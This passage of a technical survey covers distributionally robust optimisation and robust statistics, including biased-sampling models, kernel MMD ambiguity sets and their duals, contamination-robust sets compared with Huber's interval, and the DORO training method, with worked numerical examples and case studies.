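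| 18 | 102.01 | 0.4 |

The weighted mean is 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.4 + 7.2 = 7.9. These weights are the worst for θ = 7.9, and 7.9 is the best estimate for these weights, so neither player can gain by changing alone. The best a is the second-largest loss, 62.41. Moving θ from the ordinary mean of 5 to 7.9 lowers the worst-case risk from 77.7 to 69.3 but raises the average squared error on the unweighted sample from 44 to 52.4.

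As in the earlier example of a deleted observation, the robust estimate is closer to the outlier than the mean is. This shift is in the right direction only if the 18 is a true value from an under-represented group. With the slipped decimal point, the estimate becomes 720.7, almost twice the new mean. Sahoo and colleagues conclude from this conflict with methods for contaminated data that an algorithm should not be called "robust" without specifying what it is robust to.

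The choice of L also matters. With Huber loss and δ = 3, the same adversary raises the estimate only from 2.5 to 3.33, and the slipped decimal point doesn't change it. The estimate resists the false value only while the adversary cannot give that value more than half the weight. At Γ = 3, the outlier's weight can reach 0.6. The estimate is then 9, halfway between the extremes, and the slipped decimal point raises it to 900. Samples that may be both biased and contaminated need further protection.

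### Selection that the inputs do not explain

Surveys usually record some of the characteristics that affect who answers. Sahoo and colleagues cite online surveys about vaccination in which people without a college education were under-represented by at least twenty percentage points. A statistician can adjust for education because the surveys recorded it, but distrust of health authorities, which they did not record, may also have kept people from answering.

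Their model, conditional Γ-biased sampling, limits only the unrecorded part. Let S = 1 mean that a member of the population enters the sample. The inputs x may affect the chance of selection by any amount, but among people with the same x, the outcome y may change it only by a bounded factor:

1/Γ ≤ P(S = 1 | x, y) / P(S = 1 | x) ≤ Γ.

By Bayes' rule, this ratio equals the density of y given x in the sample divided by its density in the population. The adversary may therefore reweight the outcomes at each x by factors between 1/Γ and Γ. When Γ = 1, selection depends only on the inputs, and the outcomes at each x have the same distribution in the sample and the population.

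The weights must now average to 1 at every x separately, because they turn one conditional distribution into another. Each of these constraints has its own multiplier, so the single number a becomes a function a(x).

### One minimisation over functions

For a fixed prediction rule h, let M(x, a) be the average RU loss among observations with input x when the multiplier is the number a. The worst-case risk at x is the smallest value of M(x, a) over a. If the population has the same distribution of inputs as the sample, its overall worst-case risk is the left side of

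E[min over a of M(X, a)] = min over functions a(·) of E[M(X, a(X))].

The left side minimises separately at each x, while the right side minimises once over functions, but the two are equal. For any function a(·), M(x, a(x)) is at least the minimum of M(x, ·) at every x, so the right side cannot be smaller than the left. Conversely, the function that maps each x to a minimiser of M(x, ·) attains the left side.

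This function must be measurable for its expectation to be defined. The RU loss contains the pinball loss of L − a at level Γ/(Γ + 1), so the minimiser at x is the Γ/(Γ + 1)-quantile of the losses at that x. We can choose this conditional quantile to be measurable. Kuhn and colleagues use a general theorem of this kind, by Rockafellar and Roger Wets, in both the divergence dual and the transport dual, so that the adversary can choose each point's weight or destination separately.

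The exchange requires a class of functions whose value at one x can change without affecting the values at other x. If a(·) must be linear or constant, the minimum is in general only an upper bound on the worst-case risk. A constant a gives the exact answer for unconditional Γ-biased sampling, a different problem in which the weights need to average to 1 only over the whole sample.

The same reasoning applies to h. If h can be any function, the best prediction at each x depends only on the outcomes at that x, so the distribution of inputs in the population does not matter. Sahoo and colleagues prove that minimising the average RU loss over h and a on the biased sample solves the robust problem for every permitted input distribution. This result requires every kind of person in the population to appear in the sample.

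Fitting a linear rule means accepting larger errors at some x to reduce errors at others, so the input distribution matters. The statistician must weight each observation by how common its inputs are in the population relative to the sample. The function a still has to be flexible, because the quantiles of a linear rule's losses may not be linear in x.

### Two groups with different spreads

The conditional and unconditional versions can give very different predictions. In Sahoo and colleagues' example, a quarter of the sample belongs to group 0, where the outcome is 4 or −4, and the rest belongs to group 1, where it is 10 or −10. In both groups, the positive value has probability 2/3. Under squared loss, the ordinary predictions are the group means, 4/3 and 10/3.

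A statistician who suspects that positive values are over-represented would lower both predictions, as the conditional version does. For Γ up to 1.5, the adversary raises the probability of the negative value from 1/3 to Γ/3, so the prediction is (1 − 2Γ/3) times the group's positive value.

| Γ | Group 0, conditional | Group 1, conditional | Group 0, unconditional | Group 1, unconditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
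| 1 | 1.33 | 3.33 | 1.33 | 3.33 |
| 1.2 | 0.80 | 2.00 | 1.33 | 2.42 |
| 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 1.33 | 1.00 |

In the unconditional version, the adversary moves as much weight as it can from group 0 to group 1, where the errors are larger. Both outcomes in group 0 get the lowest permitted weight, so the ratio of their weights stays the same, and so does the prediction for group 0. At Γ = 1.5, the prediction for group 1 is lower than the prediction for group 0, although the two groups differ only in scale and group 1 has the higher mean.

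Moving weight between the groups raises the reported risk but doesn't help determine how to predict, because the model already uses each person's group as an input. The unconditional version also needs a larger Γ to cover the same sampling bias, because its limit applies to the combined bias from recorded and unrecorded variables.

The same thing happens in a simulation with 10,000 training observations. For inputs below 6, the outcomes form two bands, and the sample contains few observations from the upper one. For inputs above 6, the outcomes lie near 10 or −10 with equal probability, so no rule can predict them well. The conditional method moves its predictions towards the upper band for inputs below 6. The unconditional method stays close to the ordinary fit because the adversary concentrates on the unpredictable region.

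### Training two networks

Sahoo and colleagues represent h and a by two neural networks. Both receive the same inputs; the first outputs a prediction and the second a threshold for the loss. Each training step computes the RU loss from these outputs and the recorded outcome, then updates both networks together by gradient descent. The term (L − a)₊ uses a standard neural network operation, so training needs no special software. In the unconditional version, a single trainable number replaces the second network.

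A very flexible network can fit the training data perfectly, making every loss zero, so reweighting the losses has no effect. To prevent this, the method holds out part of the biased sample and keeps the version of the networks with the lowest RU loss on the held-out data.

The statistical guarantee covers fits by polynomials or splines whose number of terms grows with the sample. Suppose the data are bounded, the outcomes have a smooth, positive density at each x, and the best robust rule has p derivatives in d inputs. The errors in h and a are then of order

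(log n / n)^(p/(2p + d)).

Apart from the logarithm, this is the best possible rate for ordinary regression under the same smoothness, so the extra function does not slow learning. The proof is difficult mainly because the RU loss is not strongly convex, meaning its average need not curve upwards everywhere. Sahoo and colleagues show that the average does curve upwards near its minimum, which is enough for the proof.

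However, the rate is slow when there are many inputs. With two derivatives and 20 inputs, the exponent is 1/12, so halving the error takes about 4,000 times as much data. The guarantee also assumes that L is strongly convex and twice differentiable. Squared loss meets these conditions, but the Huber and pinball losses do not. The duality result still covers those two losses because it requires only convexity.

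### Hospital stays

In the first case study, Sahoo and colleagues predict how many days patients spend in intensive care. The data, from the public MIMIC-III database, cover 19,571 patients with stays of up to ten days. The 20 inputs are demographic details and medical measurements from the first 24 hours. The training set has 7,045 patients, the validation set 4,697 and the test set 7,829.

They created the bias by resampling the training and validation sets. In one design, a patient's chance of selection was proportional to how common their length of stay was, so typical stays became even more common. In the other, it was inversely proportional to the square of that frequency, which made rare stays common. They aimed for a low mean squared error on the original test set.

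As Γ rose through 2, 4, 8 and 16, the conditional method's error fell on the original population and rose on the biased one. The unconditional method improved only modestly on the original population, and its trade-off between the two errors was much the same as that of ordinary fitting.

The design favours the method. Selection depends directly on the outcome, and in both versions the under-represented stays are unlike those that dominate the biased sample. A model fitted to that sample therefore tends to have large losses on the under-represented stays, and the adversary gives more weight to large losses.

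### Mental health surveys

The second case study uses a real difference between two surveys from 2021. The training data are 1,121,213 responses to the US Census Bureau's online Household Pulse Survey, which had a response rate of 2–10%. The target data are 423,807 responses to the Behavioral Risk Factor Surveillance System, a telephone survey by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention with a response rate of 44%. Earlier research found that the online survey gave implausibly high estimates of anxiety and depression.

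The models predict the PHQ-4, a screening score for anxiety and depression that runs from 0 to 12, from 44 inputs, including age, income and state unemployment. Sahoo and colleagues trained on 403,636 online responses, validated on 269,091 and kept 448,486 for testing. They used the telephone data only to evaluate the models and, in the weighted versions, to adjust for differences in the inputs.

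Increasing Γ lowered the loss on the telephone survey and raised it on the online one, until Γ became too large and the telephone loss rose as well. The conditional method did better than the unconditional one at every Γ. Weighting by the inputs improved linear models slightly further but made little difference for neural networks, as the theory predicts for a flexible h.

Part of this success depends on how they wrote the loss. For a predicted score m and an actual score Y, they use the Poisson loss m − Y log m, which omits the log Y! term of the full negative log-likelihood. That term does not depend on the prediction, so omitting it does not change an ordinary fit. But omitting it does change which losses are largest, and therefore whom the adversary gives more weight.

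Without that term, the loss is largest for people with a score of 0 whenever m exceeds 1. The adversary then shifts weight towards low scores, and the robust prediction is the lowest average score that the permitted weights can produce, or 1 if that average is below 1. This corrects in the right direction for a survey that overstates distress. With the full likelihood and m = 3, a score of 12 has a loss of 9.8 and a score of 0 has a loss of 3, so the adversary would add weight to the highest scores first.

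The comparison also assumes that the surveys' results differ only because different people answered. The 2021 telephone survey did not include the PHQ-4, so Sahoo and colleagues estimated the scores from another question, using a conversion based on 2018 responses from Guam, Ohio, Oregon and Tennessee. If this conversion was inaccurate, or if people reported less distress to an interviewer, the effect would look the same as sampling bias.

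### Choosing Γ

The biased sample contains no information about the right Γ, because it does not show which outcomes are missing. In both case studies, picking the best Γ from the results would require outcomes from the target population, which a statistician would not normally have. Sahoo and colleagues call the choice of Γ a key limitation of their work.

They suggest two ways to find a plausible range for Γ. One way, given data from two hospitals, is to check which values make a model trained at either hospital work well at the other. This helps if the hospitals differ from each other about as much as either differs from the places where the model will be used.

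The second way requires only the population's inputs. The statistician treats each input in turn as if it were the outcome and measures, as a ratio, how much its distribution given the other inputs differs between the sample and the population. The statistician then sets Γ to the largest of these ratios or to a high quantile of them. This assumes that selection depends on the outcome no more strongly than on the recorded inputs.

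## Ambiguity sets defined by test functions, and a dual over a kernel space

Whether an adversary moves the data or reweights it, the damage shows up as a change in the average of some function. One can therefore limit the adversary directly, by choosing a class F of test functions and capping how much the average of any of them may change. The largest change is a distance between distributions, called an integral probability metric:

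D(P, Q) = sup over f in F of |E_P[f(Z)] − E_Q[f(Z)]|.

As Blanchet and colleagues set out, two of the distances used so far have this form. If F is the set of functions whose slope never exceeds 1 in absolute value, D is the type-1 Wasserstein distance. If F is the set of functions with values between −½ and ½, D is the total variation distance. If F is the unit ball of a reproducing kernel Hilbert space, D is a third distance, the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). The table compares the three distances when one value in the sample 0, 1, 2, 4, 18 changes.

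| Change to the sample | Slope at most 1 | Values within ±½ | Gaussian kernel, bandwidth 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 becomes 19 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.066 |
| 18 becomes 4 | 2.8 | 0.2 | 0.283 |
| 18 becomes 1,800 | 356.4 | 0.2 | 0.283 |

The kernel distance depends on how far a value moves when the move is short, like Wasserstein distance, but levels off for long moves, like total variation.

### Functions built from a kernel

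A kernel k(x, y) is a symmetric function that measures how similar two points are. The Gaussian kernel, exp(−(x − y)²/(2σ²)), is 1 when the points coincide and falls towards zero as they move apart, at a rate set by the bandwidth σ. With x fixed, k(x, ·) is a bump centred at x.

Adding bumps with positive or negative weights gives functions f = a₁k(x₁, ·) + … + a_mk(x_m, ·). The squared norm ‖f‖² is the sum of aᵢaⱼk(xᵢ, xⱼ) over all pairs i and j, which is never negative for a valid kernel. These functions and their limits form the reproducing kernel Hilbert space. A function with a small norm is small and smooth. The inner product of two bumps k(x, ·) and k(y, ·) is k(x, y), so the inner product of f with k(x, ·) is f(x).

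Distributions fit into the same space. The embedding μ_P is the average of the bumps k(Z, ·) when Z follows P, and the inner product of f with μ_P is E_P[f(Z)]. The difference between two expectations is therefore the inner product of f with μ_P − μ_Q. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, its largest value over functions of norm at most 1 is ‖μ_P − μ_Q‖, and

MMD(P, Q)² = E[k(X, X′)] + E[k(Y, Y′)] − 2E[k(X, Y)],

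where X and X′ are independent draws from P, and Y and Y′ from Q. The search over test functions thus reduces to three averages, whereas computing a Wasserstein distance generally means solving a transport problem.

The kernel determines which differences between distributions the distance can detect. Zhu and colleagues give the example of the linear kernel xy, whose space contains only linear functions. Two normal distributions with mean zero are then at distance zero whatever their variances, so every ball around one contains the other. The kernel (1 + xy)² adds quadratic functions, and a ball of radius zero then contains all distributions with the same mean and variance as its center, which is Scarf's ambiguity set. The Gaussian kernel is universal, meaning that on a closed, bounded domain, functions in its space can approximate any continuous function as closely as desired. Different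 distributions on such a domain are therefore always a positive distance apart.

### The dual and the separating hyperplane

Let the adversary choose any distribution within MMD r of the sample. Moving from the sample to such a distribution changes the average of f by at most r‖f‖. The dual problem of Zhu and colleagues is to minimise, over a number f₀ and a function f in the kernel space,

f₀ + average of f(zᵢ) + r‖f‖,

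subject to f₀ + f(z) ≥ ℓ(θ, z) at every possible z.

The theorem gives a zero duality gap under three conditions. The domain of the data must be compact, which for numbers means closed and bounded. The loss must be upper semicontinuous in z, so it may jump if it takes the higher value at the jump, but it need not be convex in z. The permitted embeddings must form a closed, convex set with a non-empty relative interior.

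The proof separates two convex sets, A and B. The cone A contains the triples (total mass, embedding, integral of the loss) of all non-negative measures on the domain. The set B contains the triples (1, μ, t + e) for all permitted embeddings μ, where t is the worst-case risk and e is a small positive number. The two sets cannot meet, because a shared triple would come from a permitted distribution with expected loss t + e, which exceeds the worst case.

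A hyperplane therefore separates them. It has a coefficient f₀ for the mass, a function f for the embedding and a coefficient for the loss. A worst-case distribution exists because the domain is compact, and this forces the last coefficient to be negative, so we can rescale it to −1. On A, the separation then gives

f₀ × mass + integral of f − integral of ℓ ≥ 0.

For a point mass at z, this inequality becomes the dual constraint f₀ + f(z) ≥ ℓ(θ, z). On B, the separation gives f₀ + ⟨f, μ⟩ < t + e for every permitted μ, so the dual objective at (f₀, f) is at most t + e. Since e can be as small as we like, the dual value is t.

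### A majorant for the Huber loss

With a simpler kernel than the Gaussian, we can work out the best majorant by hand. Suppose all values lie between 0 and 20, and let k(x, y) be the smaller of x and y. Every function in the space then has f(0) = 0, and ‖f‖² is the integral of the squared slope, so a test function may be steep over a short stretch but not over a long one. The distance between two distributions is the square root of the integrated squared difference between their cumulative distribution functions.

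With δ = 3 and θ = 2.5, the sample's average Huber loss is 9.5. For r = 0.5, the majorant that minimizes the dual objective connects the loss values at the five observations and at the upper limit 20 with straight lines. It lies on or above the loss because the loss is convex.

| Value z | Huber loss | Majorant f₀ + f | Weight in the sample | Worst-case weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.125 | 3.125 | 0.2 | 0.284 |
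| 1 | 1.125 | 1.125 | 0.2 | 0.158 |
| 2 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.2 | 0.137 |
| 3 | 0.125 | 0.625 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.125 | 1.125 | 0.2 | 0.099 |
| 11 | 21 | 21.56 | 0 | 0 |
| 18 | 42 | 42 | 0.2 | 0.197 |
| 20 | 48 | 48 | 0 | 0.126 |

The majorant's norm is 11.95, so its dual objective value is 9.5 + 0.5 × 11.95 = 15.48. No majorant gives a smaller value, because the weights in the last column give an expected loss of 15.48 and lie exactly 0.5 from the sample. These weights can be found by requiring equality in the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which makes the slope of the majorant at z proportional to the share of the sample at or below z minus the share of the worst-case distribution at or below z.

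The Huber loss minus its value at zero also belongs to this space. Its norm is 12.03, so using it instead of the majorant gives a slightly looser bound of 15.51. Minimising the worst-case risk over θ moves the estimate from 2.5 to about 2.62, towards the outlier, and lowers the risk by less than 0.01.

The upper limit on the data matters much more. If values up to 1,800 are possible, the worst-case risk at θ = 2.5 rises from 15.48 to 73.1, because the adversary can move a small amount of probability mass very far.

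### Losses without a known slope

The penalty for a type-1 Wasserstein ball requires the Lipschitz constant of the loss, which is often unknown for a neural network. The general transport dual does not need this constant, but it requires finding the most damaging destination for every observation, which can be just as hard. Nemmour, Schölkopf and Zhu (2021), in *Distributional Robustness Regularized Scenario Optimization with Application to Model Predictive Control*, note a similar formula for kernels, in which the worst-case risk of a loss in the kernel space is its average plus r times its norm. But the norm is usually unknown too, and many losses do not belong to the space.

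The dual requires only the norm of the majorant, which is easy to compute. Suppose the loss is 1 when a value is at least 19 and 0 otherwise, so the expected loss is a probability. This loss jumps, so it has no Lipschitz constant and lies outside the space in the example. A ramp that rises from 0 at 18 to 1 at 19 lies above the loss and has norm 1. With r = 0.1, the ramp gives an upper bound of 0.1 on the probability, and the adversary reaches this bound by moving half of the mass at 18 up to 19.

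MMD also makes it easier to choose a ball that contains the distribution behind the data. With a Gaussian kernel and n observations, a ball of radius 1/√n + √(2 log(1/α)/n) contains that distribution with probability at least 1 − α in any number of dimensions. For n = 100 and 95% confidence, the radius is 0.345. Dimension can still affect the result through ‖f‖, because a majorant in many dimensions may need a large norm.

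With a bounded kernel such as the Gaussian, however, the bounded domain is essential. *Bulk-Calibrated Credal Ambiguity Sets* shows that if k(z, z) never exceeds κ², a ball of radius 2κε contains every mixture of the sample distribution with a fraction ε of arbitrary contamination. On an unbounded domain, the worst-case risk of the Huber and pinball losses is therefore infinite for any positive radius. Over a type-1 Wasserstein ball, the worst-case risk of these losses stays finite, because the amount of probability mass that can move shrinks toward zero as the distance grows.

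### Solving a problem with infinitely many constraints

Zhu and colleagues propose two ways to handle the constraint, which must hold at every point of the domain. The first imposes it only at M chosen points. The best f is then a weighted sum of kernel functions centred at the observations and the chosen points, which leaves finitely many unknowns. If the loss is convex in θ, a standard convex solver can find them.

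The second method replaces the constraints with a single average. Let ζ be a random point whose distribution gives positive probability to every open region. For a continuous loss, f₀ + f is a majorant exactly when the average of max(ℓ(θ, ζ) − f₀ − f(ζ), 0) is zero. Each step draws data and random points, estimates the gradients of the objective and of the average violation, and updates θ, f₀ and f. Random cosine waves approximate the kernel functions, so the computation per step does not grow with the number of observations. The method works with neural networks, and its convergence guarantee depends on the stochastic optimisation routine.

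Kernel Mirror Prox, a later algorithm, works with both the primal and dual variables. *Analysis of Kernel Mirror Prox for Measure Optimization* (2024) bounds the worst-case risk of the algorithm's decision after a given number of iterations, so the bound includes the error from stopping early.

### Experiments with shifted data

Zhu and colleagues first tested kernel DRO on a least-squares problem with a 10 × 10 matrix that depends on an uncertain number between −1 and 1. They trained on ten values drawn uniformly from −0.5 to 0.5 and tested on intervals up to five times as wide, with 500 test values in each of ten trials. Ordinary fitting got worse quickly as the interval widened. Plain robust optimization was the most stable but had a higher loss when there was little shift, and kernel DRO fell between the two.

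With a radius of 0.5, the theoretical bound held until the test interval was about 2.5 times as wide as the training interval. At that width, the MMD between training and test data also passed 0.5. However, once the test interval is more than twice as wide as the training interval, some test values lie outside the range from −1 to 1, where the theorem does not apply.

The second experiment trained neural networks with two hidden layers of 64 units to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones. Zhu and colleagues trained five networks with each method and tested each network on 500 images with adversarial changes to the pixels. Kernel DRO, with a radius of 0.5, withstood these changes better than ordinary training and lost little accuracy on unchanged images. Adversarial training, which fits the network to deliberately altered images, performed best under large changes but worst on unchanged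 images. The researchers checked the kernel method's constraint at 3,000 random points, too few to cover the 784-dimensional pixel space, so the results support the algorithm but do not confirm the guarantee.

Nemmour, Schölkopf and Zhu applied the dual to a controller that plans a system's movements from 34 simulated disturbances. The controller was meant to satisfy the constraints with probability 0.85 even when the model of the system was slightly wrong. At the larger of two model errors, a standard controller satisfied them with frequency 0.812 and the kernel version with frequency 0.996. A method that requires less computation, which penalises the steepest slope of the constraint at the sampled points, reached 0.994. The improvement therefore did not require the kernel majorant, and both methods were far more cautious than the target required.

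### Between the sampled points

Zhu and colleagues give an example in which the bound fails because the constraint is enforced only at the observations. The example uses a single observation at 0, a Gaussian kernel with bandwidth √2, and a loss of max(|θ + z| − 1, 0). With r = √(2 − 2/e), or about 1.12, θ = 0 and f = 0 are feasible in the relaxed problem and give a worst-case risk of zero. But the ball contains a distribution with half its mass at 0 and half at 2, which has an expected loss of ½. In the Huber example above, dropping the constraint at 20 lowers the computed risk from 15.48 to 15.09, because the function then stays flat beyond 18 while the loss keeps rising.

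Adding more points reduces the error. With finitely many points, the program gives the worst-case risk over distributions supported on them, so its value never exceeds the true worst-case risk. On an unbounded domain, the value may not converge as points are added. *Bulk-Calibrated Credal Ambiguity Sets* warns that increasingly extreme sampled points can dominate the result.

For the Huber and pinball losses in one dimension, checking the constraint on a fine grid can certify the majorant. A function f in the Gaussian kernel space has slope at most ‖f‖/σ, and the loss has slope at most L. If the constraint holds on a grid with spacing h, raising f₀ by (‖f‖/σ + L)h/2 makes it hold everywhere. With L = δ = 3, σ = 3, ‖f‖ = 30 and h = 0.01, this adds only 0.065 to the bound. But the certificate requires L, a constant the kernel method was meant to avoid needing, and the number of grid points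 grows exponentially with the dimension.

A statistical guarantee is possible without a grid. In *Maximum Mean Discrepancy Distributionally Robust Nonlinear Chance-Constrained Optimization with Finite-Sample Guarantee*, Nemmour, Kremer and colleagues (2022) study decisions that must satisfy a constraint with high probability. They regard the exact dual as intractable in practice and impose the majorant constraint only at the N observations. If the ball contains the distribution P that generated the data, the majorant's average under P is at most its value in the dual objective. Because the loss does not exceed the majorant at any observation, the average loss under P can exceed the majorant's average only by a sampling error of order 1/√N, whatever the dimension.

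This guarantee covers P but not the other distributions in the ball, which may put their mass between observations. The proof also applies a concentration inequality for fixed functions to functions chosen from the same data. Nemmour, Kremer and colleagues remark that uniform convergence results can extend it to all decisions and majorants at once, but they do not carry this out.

Their simulation supports the method for data without a shift. They divided a budget among three investments and checked the risk constraint on a million new draws. The decision made without an ambiguity set violated the constraint at every sample size, while the robust decisions satisfied it with 100 or more observations. Choosing the radius by resampling the data made the robust decisions less cautious. For 100 draws from a standard normal distribution, the resampling procedure gave 0.013, but as printed it computes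 the squared MMD, so the corresponding radius is about 0.114.

Writing f₀ + f − ℓ as a sum of squares certifies the constraint everywhere, because a sum of squares is never negative. For polynomials, *Sum-of-squares relaxations for polynomial min-max problems over simple sets* (2023) uses the fact that such an identity holds everywhere if it holds at enough well-placed points. The Huber and pinball losses are piecewise polynomial, so with a polynomial kernel one could certify a majorant on each piece. The Gaussian kernel's space has infinitely many dimensions, so agreement at finitely many points no longer proves the identity. Adding a regulariser lets the sum-of-squares method run with such kernels, but does not by itself restore the exact certificate.

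## A worst-case set centred on contaminated data

The balls in the preceding sections are centred on the sample as recorded, including any false values. These often have the largest losses, so an adversary who reweights the data gives them more weight. In the earlier example, this raised the squared-loss estimate for 0, 1, 2, 4, 18 from 5 to 7.9. An adversary who can move mass does further damage because, as *Generalized Resilience and Robust Statistics* (2019) points out, the worst case typically moves outlying points even farther out, whereas protection against contamination requires resisting them.

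### Moving a fraction of the mass anywhere

Suppose the ambiguity set allows a fraction ε of the mass to move to any place. It then contains the mixture that keeps a share 1 − ε of the sample distribution and puts the rest on a single point z. The expected loss of this mixture is (1 − ε) times the average loss plus ε times the loss at z. Since the adversary may choose any z,

worst-case risk ≥ (1 − ε) × average loss + ε × largest possible loss.

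If the loss is unbounded, the right side is infinite for every model and every ε > 0, so the worst-case risk cannot rank the models. This applies to the Huber and pinball losses. Their bounded slopes kept the risk finite when the adversary was penalized for distance, but here there is no such penalty.

The bound is not exact, because the adversary can also choose which mass to move. It takes mass from the observations that fit best and moves it to the worst possible point. For a total variation ball, Li and colleagues give the exact value by replacing the average loss in the formula with the average of the largest 1 − ε share of the losses.

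Suppose all values lie between 0 and 20, and let ε = 0.2. For the Huber loss with δ = 3 and θ = 2.5, the lower bound on the worst-case risk is 0.8 × 9.5 + 0.2 × 48 = 17.2. The exact value is 19.1, which the adversary reaches by moving the data point at 2 to 20. Minimising the worst-case risk raises the Huber estimate from 2.5 to 3. Under squared loss, the adversary moves the point at 4 to 20 instead, and the estimate rises from 5 to 8.2.

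In *DORO*, Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021) show the same problem in real data. They trained a small neural network on COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether a person will reoffend within two years. They compared ordinary training with two worst-case methods, one based on the χ²-divergence and one on the average of the largest losses. The worst-case methods had lower accuracy, overall and in the worst-off of four demographic groups, and their accuracy jumped up and down during training.

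Zhai and colleagues then deleted 1,000 of the 5,049 training records in five rounds, each time removing the 200 with the largest losses. Both worst-case methods became accurate and stable. Deleting high-loss records also removes genuine hard cases, so this improvement alone does not show that outliers caused the earlier problems. In a more convincing test, they flipped 20% of the labels in the cleaned data. This hardly affected ordinary training but made the worst-case methods inaccurate and unstable again.

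### The smallest set with a given coverage

One might suspect that these sets are simply too large. Chan, Van Parys and Bennouna (2024), in *From Distributional Robustness to Robust Statistics*, prove that without further assumptions a smaller set would not do. Their set comes from *Holistic Robust Data-Driven Decisions* (2022) and allows for two sources of error in turn. An adversary first changes the distribution of interest P into Q, with total variation distance at most ε. Chance then makes the sample distribution P̂ differ from Q. The set contains every P for which some Q satisfies

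KL(P̂, Q) ≤ r and TV(Q, P) ≤ ε.

Here KL(P̂, Q) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average under P̂ of the logarithm of P̂'s density divided by Q's. The Kullback–Leibler ball for biased samples had the two distributions in the opposite order and contained only reweightings of the data, but in this order Q may also put mass on values outside the data. Q may keep a share e^(−r) of the sample distribution and put the rest on any single point. With r = 0.05, that point can receive 4.9% of the mass, so the worst-case risk of an unbounded loss is infinite even when ε = 0.

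A confidence set has the required coverage if its probability of missing P falls faster than e^(−rn) as the sample size n grows, for every P and every way the adversary can corrupt a fraction ε of it. Chan and colleagues prove that any closed set that has this coverage and changes continuously with the data contains the KL-TV set.

The proof starts with a rival set that, when the data look like P̂, omits some P that the KL-TV set includes. By the definition of the KL-TV set, P has a corrupted version Q with KL(P̂, Q) ≤ r. By continuity, the rival also omits P for all data close to P̂. Sanov's theorem, a standard result on rare events, implies that a sample from Q looks like P̂ with probability roughly e^(−n KL(P̂, Q)), which is at least e^(−rn). The rival therefore misses P too often when the data come from Q.

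For continuous data, the KL-TV set itself is too small to have the coverage. A continuous distribution gives probability zero to the finite set of points in a sample. Corruption can put at most ε of the mass on those points, so the divergence is at least log(1/ε). For ε = 0.1 this bound is about 2.3, and the set contains no continuous distribution if r is smaller than that. Chan and colleagues restore the coverage by also including sample distributions slightly different from P̂. The enlarged set shrinks to the KL-TV set as the permitted difference goes to zero.

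### The comparison with Huber's interval

Suppose that P belongs to a location family, so its shape is known but its centre is not. Suppose also that its density is symmetric and log-concave, like the normal density. The KL-TV set then reduces to a set of plausible centres. It no longer contains distributions that put mass on one remote point, because they have the wrong shape.

A simpler way to report plausible centres is an interval of fixed half-width Δ around an estimate. Chan and colleagues prove that centring the interval on a Huber estimate gives the smallest half-width that achieves the required coverage. The KL-TV set lies inside every continuous set with that coverage, so it is never wider than this interval.

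The problem of distinguishing two possible centres, −Δ and Δ, shows why Huber's estimate appears. The adversary corrupts a fraction ε of each distribution to make the two as hard to tell apart as possible. It changes the ratio of their densities only where that ratio is extreme, and makes it constant there. The log-ratio is then the clean log-ratio capped at ±k, for some k. For normal data with standard deviation 1, the clean log-ratio is 2Δx, so the capped version is 2Δ times the Huber score with threshold k/(2Δ).

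Let q₋ and q₊ be the two corrupted densities, and let r(Δ) = −log ∫√(q₋q₊). When the true centre is −Δ, the estimate based on this score exceeds zero with probability at most e^(−n r(Δ)), however the adversary corrupts the data. The distribution with density proportional to √(q₋q₊) is at divergence r(Δ) from both q₋ and q₊. If the data look like this distribution and r is at least r(Δ), the KL-TV set contains both −Δ and Δ, so an interval that covers both centres must have length at least 2Δ. The two arguments give the same limit on Δ.

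For standard normal data with ε = 0.1 and r = 0.05, the half-width is 0.66, compared with √(2r), or 0.32, without contamination. For the hardest data, the KL-TV set and Huber's interval are identical. The Huber threshold is about 0.56, roughly half the 1.14 that minimises the worst-case variance in the 1964 game. As r goes to zero, the median becomes optimal.

The two sets can differ at higher values of r. For ε = 0.1, the table gives the half-width of Huber's interval and the largest half-width that the KL-TV set can have in the limit of large samples.

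| r | Huber interval | KL-TV set, large samples |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| 0.40 | 1.80 | 1.48 |
| 0.90 | infinite | 2.27 |

Huber's interval has to allow for every possible sample. In the last two rows, the samples that require the full width don't resemble a 10% corruption of any normal distribution with standard deviation 1, so they eventually stop occurring. The KL-TV set can also have gaps. At r = 0.43, for the hardest data, it consists of the centres from −2 to −0.83 and from 0.83 to 2, which excludes Huber's estimate of 0. These gaps make the KL-TV set hard to compute, which is the practical argument for Huber's interval.

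Chan and colleagues conclude that worst-case methods are conservative because they usually assume nothing about the shape of P. If P can be any distribution, an extreme value may be genuine and no method can safely discard it, whereas if P is known to be normal, a value 15 standard deviations from the rest is almost certainly contamination. *Generalized Resilience and Robust Statistics* had similarly concluded that when the adversary may choose only distributions with suitable structure, the min-max estimate resists outliers and is optimal with unlimited data.

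In a location family, minimising the worst-case loss can give Huber's estimate. The expected Huber loss of a forecast grows with its distance from the true centre, so if the plausible centres form an interval centred on Huber's estimate, that estimate has the smallest worst-case loss. This requires knowing the shape of the clean distribution, and Chan and colleagues leave open whether such an assumption is justified in practice.

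### Discarding the largest losses first

DORO, the method of Zhai and colleagues, does not assume a shape. It is meant for cases where some group makes up at least a share β of the population but the data do not record who belongs to it. The average of the largest share β of the losses is an upper limit on the average loss of any such group, so a worst-case method can protect the group without identifying it. To keep outliers from dominating this average, DORO first removes a fraction ε of the training distribution in the way that makes the worst-case risk smallest. Each training step has four parts:

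1. Draw a batch of observations and compute their losses.
2. Discard the fraction ε with the largest losses.
3. Find the threshold η that solves the dual of the worst-case problem for the remaining observations.
4. Update the model by a gradient step on the resulting objective.

With squared loss, discarding the worst-fitting fifth of the sample and averaging the rest gives 1.75, which is least trimmed squares again. If we also want protection against a shift, we can minimise the average of the two largest losses. On the full sample this gives 9, halfway between 0 and 18, and the slipped decimal point raises it to 900. If we first discard the worst-fitting observation, the estimate is 2 with or without the slipped decimal point.

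The guarantee rests on two comparisons. If the data come from (1 − ε)P + εH, removing H is one of the permitted clean-ups, so the DORO risk is never larger than the worst-case risk under P. And every permitted clean-up lies within total variation distance ε/(1 − ε) of P. This limits how far the DORO risk can fall below the clean worst-case risk, provided that the losses under P are not too heavy-tailed. Let s be an upper limit on the root-mean-square loss under P. For the model that minimises the DORO risk, the average of the largest share β of the clean losses exceeds the best attainable value by at most

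2s√(ε/(1 − ε))/β.

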